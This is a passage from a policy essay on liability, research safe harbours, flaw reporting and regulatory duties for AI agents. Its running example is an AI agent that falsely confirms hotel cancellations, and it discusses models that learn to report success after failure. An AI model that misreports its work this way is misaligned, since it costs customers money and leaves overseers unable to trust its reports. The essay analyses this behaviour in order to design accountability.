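Outside researchers might have found the false confirmations too, but companies' terms of service, written to prevent misuse, can also deter safety research (Longpre et al., 2024). Some researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or sue them. The same paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asks companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and to protect researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbour).

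A law would protect researchers better than promises, which are easy to withdraw. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But testing whether an AI agent lies about hotel bookings may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Researchers would also need enough access to make the protection worthwhile, such as permission to run thousands of automated conversations.

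A second paper by Longpre and colleagues (2025), *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes that researchers report flaws in a standard format, that developers run programmes to receive these reports, and that a shared system pass each report to other companies whose products might have the same flaw. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a problem before they publish it. That may be too long if an agent is costing customers money every day and a simple warning would protect them.

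In return, researchers should say how much their tests can establish. If 200 trials produce no errors, researchers can rule out only error rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The agent's true rate was 0.5%, so the university group had a 37% chance of seeing no false confirmations even if it did everything right. It would have needed about 600 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

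Academics should not be held liable for missing deception in good faith, because that risk might stop them from publishing. They should answer to their universities and journals for the accuracy of their methods, and should disclose who funded the work, who supplied free access, and whether a company could delay or edit the results. But a firm that sells safety certificates should be liable if it tests carelessly, because its customers pay for the right to rely on its judgment.

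### Sharing information between companies

If one developer's model has learned to report success after a failure, its competitors' models may well have learned the same from similar training. The Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. A warning from one company could help the others find the flaw before their customers do.

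Competition law limits how far developers can cooperate. American and European law both prohibit agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Engineers can generally exchange technical details of a flaw, but discussing prices, customers or release dates is risky. If several companies promised not to release any model until they had fixed the flaw, that could amount to an agreement to limit supply. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Companies could each slow down independently, but an agreement to do so would be much harder to defend in court.

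Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014, American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law, and in 2015 Congress added a temporary exemption for it. A similar exemption for AI could cover test results, examples of deceptive behaviour and ways to correct it, but not commercial plans. A public body could receive the reports and remove commercial details before passing them on, which would also give the government a copy.

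### Governments

A government that collects reports should also have to use them. If 5% of the 500 misled customers complain, that makes 25 complaints, or about one for each country in the European Union. National authorities would not see a pattern unless they pooled their records.

A duty to act is hard to enforce in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review a federal agency's decision not to take enforcement action. People also usually can't sue the federal government for damages over a policy choice, such as which companies to investigate first. These rules make sense because an agency with limited staff has to choose which cases to pursue, but they also mean that officials could ignore the engineer's report without legal consequences.

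Legislators could require an agency to acknowledge each report within a week, assign it to a named official, record a decision within 60 days, and publish how many reports led to an investigation. An independent public auditor could check a sample of closed reports. Legislators would also have to fund enough technical staff to read the reports, and protect their work from interruptions like the stop-work order at CAISI.

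### Does shared responsibility leave nobody responsible?

The strongest argument against dividing responsibility is that each additional party makes it easier for the others to be less careful. A travel agency that uses a model may skip its own tests because the developer has already tested it. The developer may run fewer tests because it expects university researchers to find any problems, and a government official may assume that all three have been careful.

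Assigning separate duties to named parties can reduce this problem. The travel agency would have to check that a cancellation had gone through before confirming it, and keep the log. The developer would have to investigate credible internal reports and warn the businesses using its model. The researchers would have to publish the limits of their test. In Daniel's case, the agency and the developer failed in their duties, and a regulator could prove each failure without calculating how much it had contributed to his loss. A named executive at each company could sign off on the company's work, so that responsibility wasn't spread across hundreds of employees.

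Even if every party performed its duties, customers could still lose money, for instance if a model learned a new kind of lie that no test covered. The company that deals with the customer should cover such losses, because the customer can find it. It should be able to recover the money from the developer if a flaw in the model caused the loss. Otherwise a small travel agency might go bankrupt over a flaw it couldn't have fixed, and its customers would then need a direct claim against the developer.

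### Does liability discourage developers from looking?

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to make AI companies civilly and criminally liable, which they argue would give the companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

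But liability that depends on what a company knew can discourage it from looking for deception, just as a reporting duty can. The engineer's report is the most damaging evidence against the developer, so a cynical lawyer might advise the company not to write down what it finds. Criminal law can strengthen this incentive. According to CNA, prosecutors could use fraud and hacking laws to argue that a company had knowingly or recklessly allowed its system's misconduct.

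Under strict liability, the developer would be liable even if it did not know about the false confirmations. If all 500 customers could recover their money, it would lose €450,000 a year. Searching its logs would cost €20,000 and fixing the problem €50,000, so doing both would save it €380,000 in the first year. Negligence can have a similar effect if courts ask what a careful developer would have discovered. The state-of-knowledge defence in the EU directive also depends on what anyone could have discovered, so deliberately not looking does not help a company.

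Companies may still hesitate to create written evidence that could be used against them. Under American federal rules, a claimant can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies don't avoid making repairs. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to send confidential analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations. Patients' lawyers generally can't obtain these analyses, but the original medical records remain available.

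A rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of a failure if the company promptly sent it to a regulator and fixed the problem. The rule should not protect the logs or an engineer's original warning, because a plaintiff would need those to prove their case. It also should not protect a company that received the warning and did nothing.
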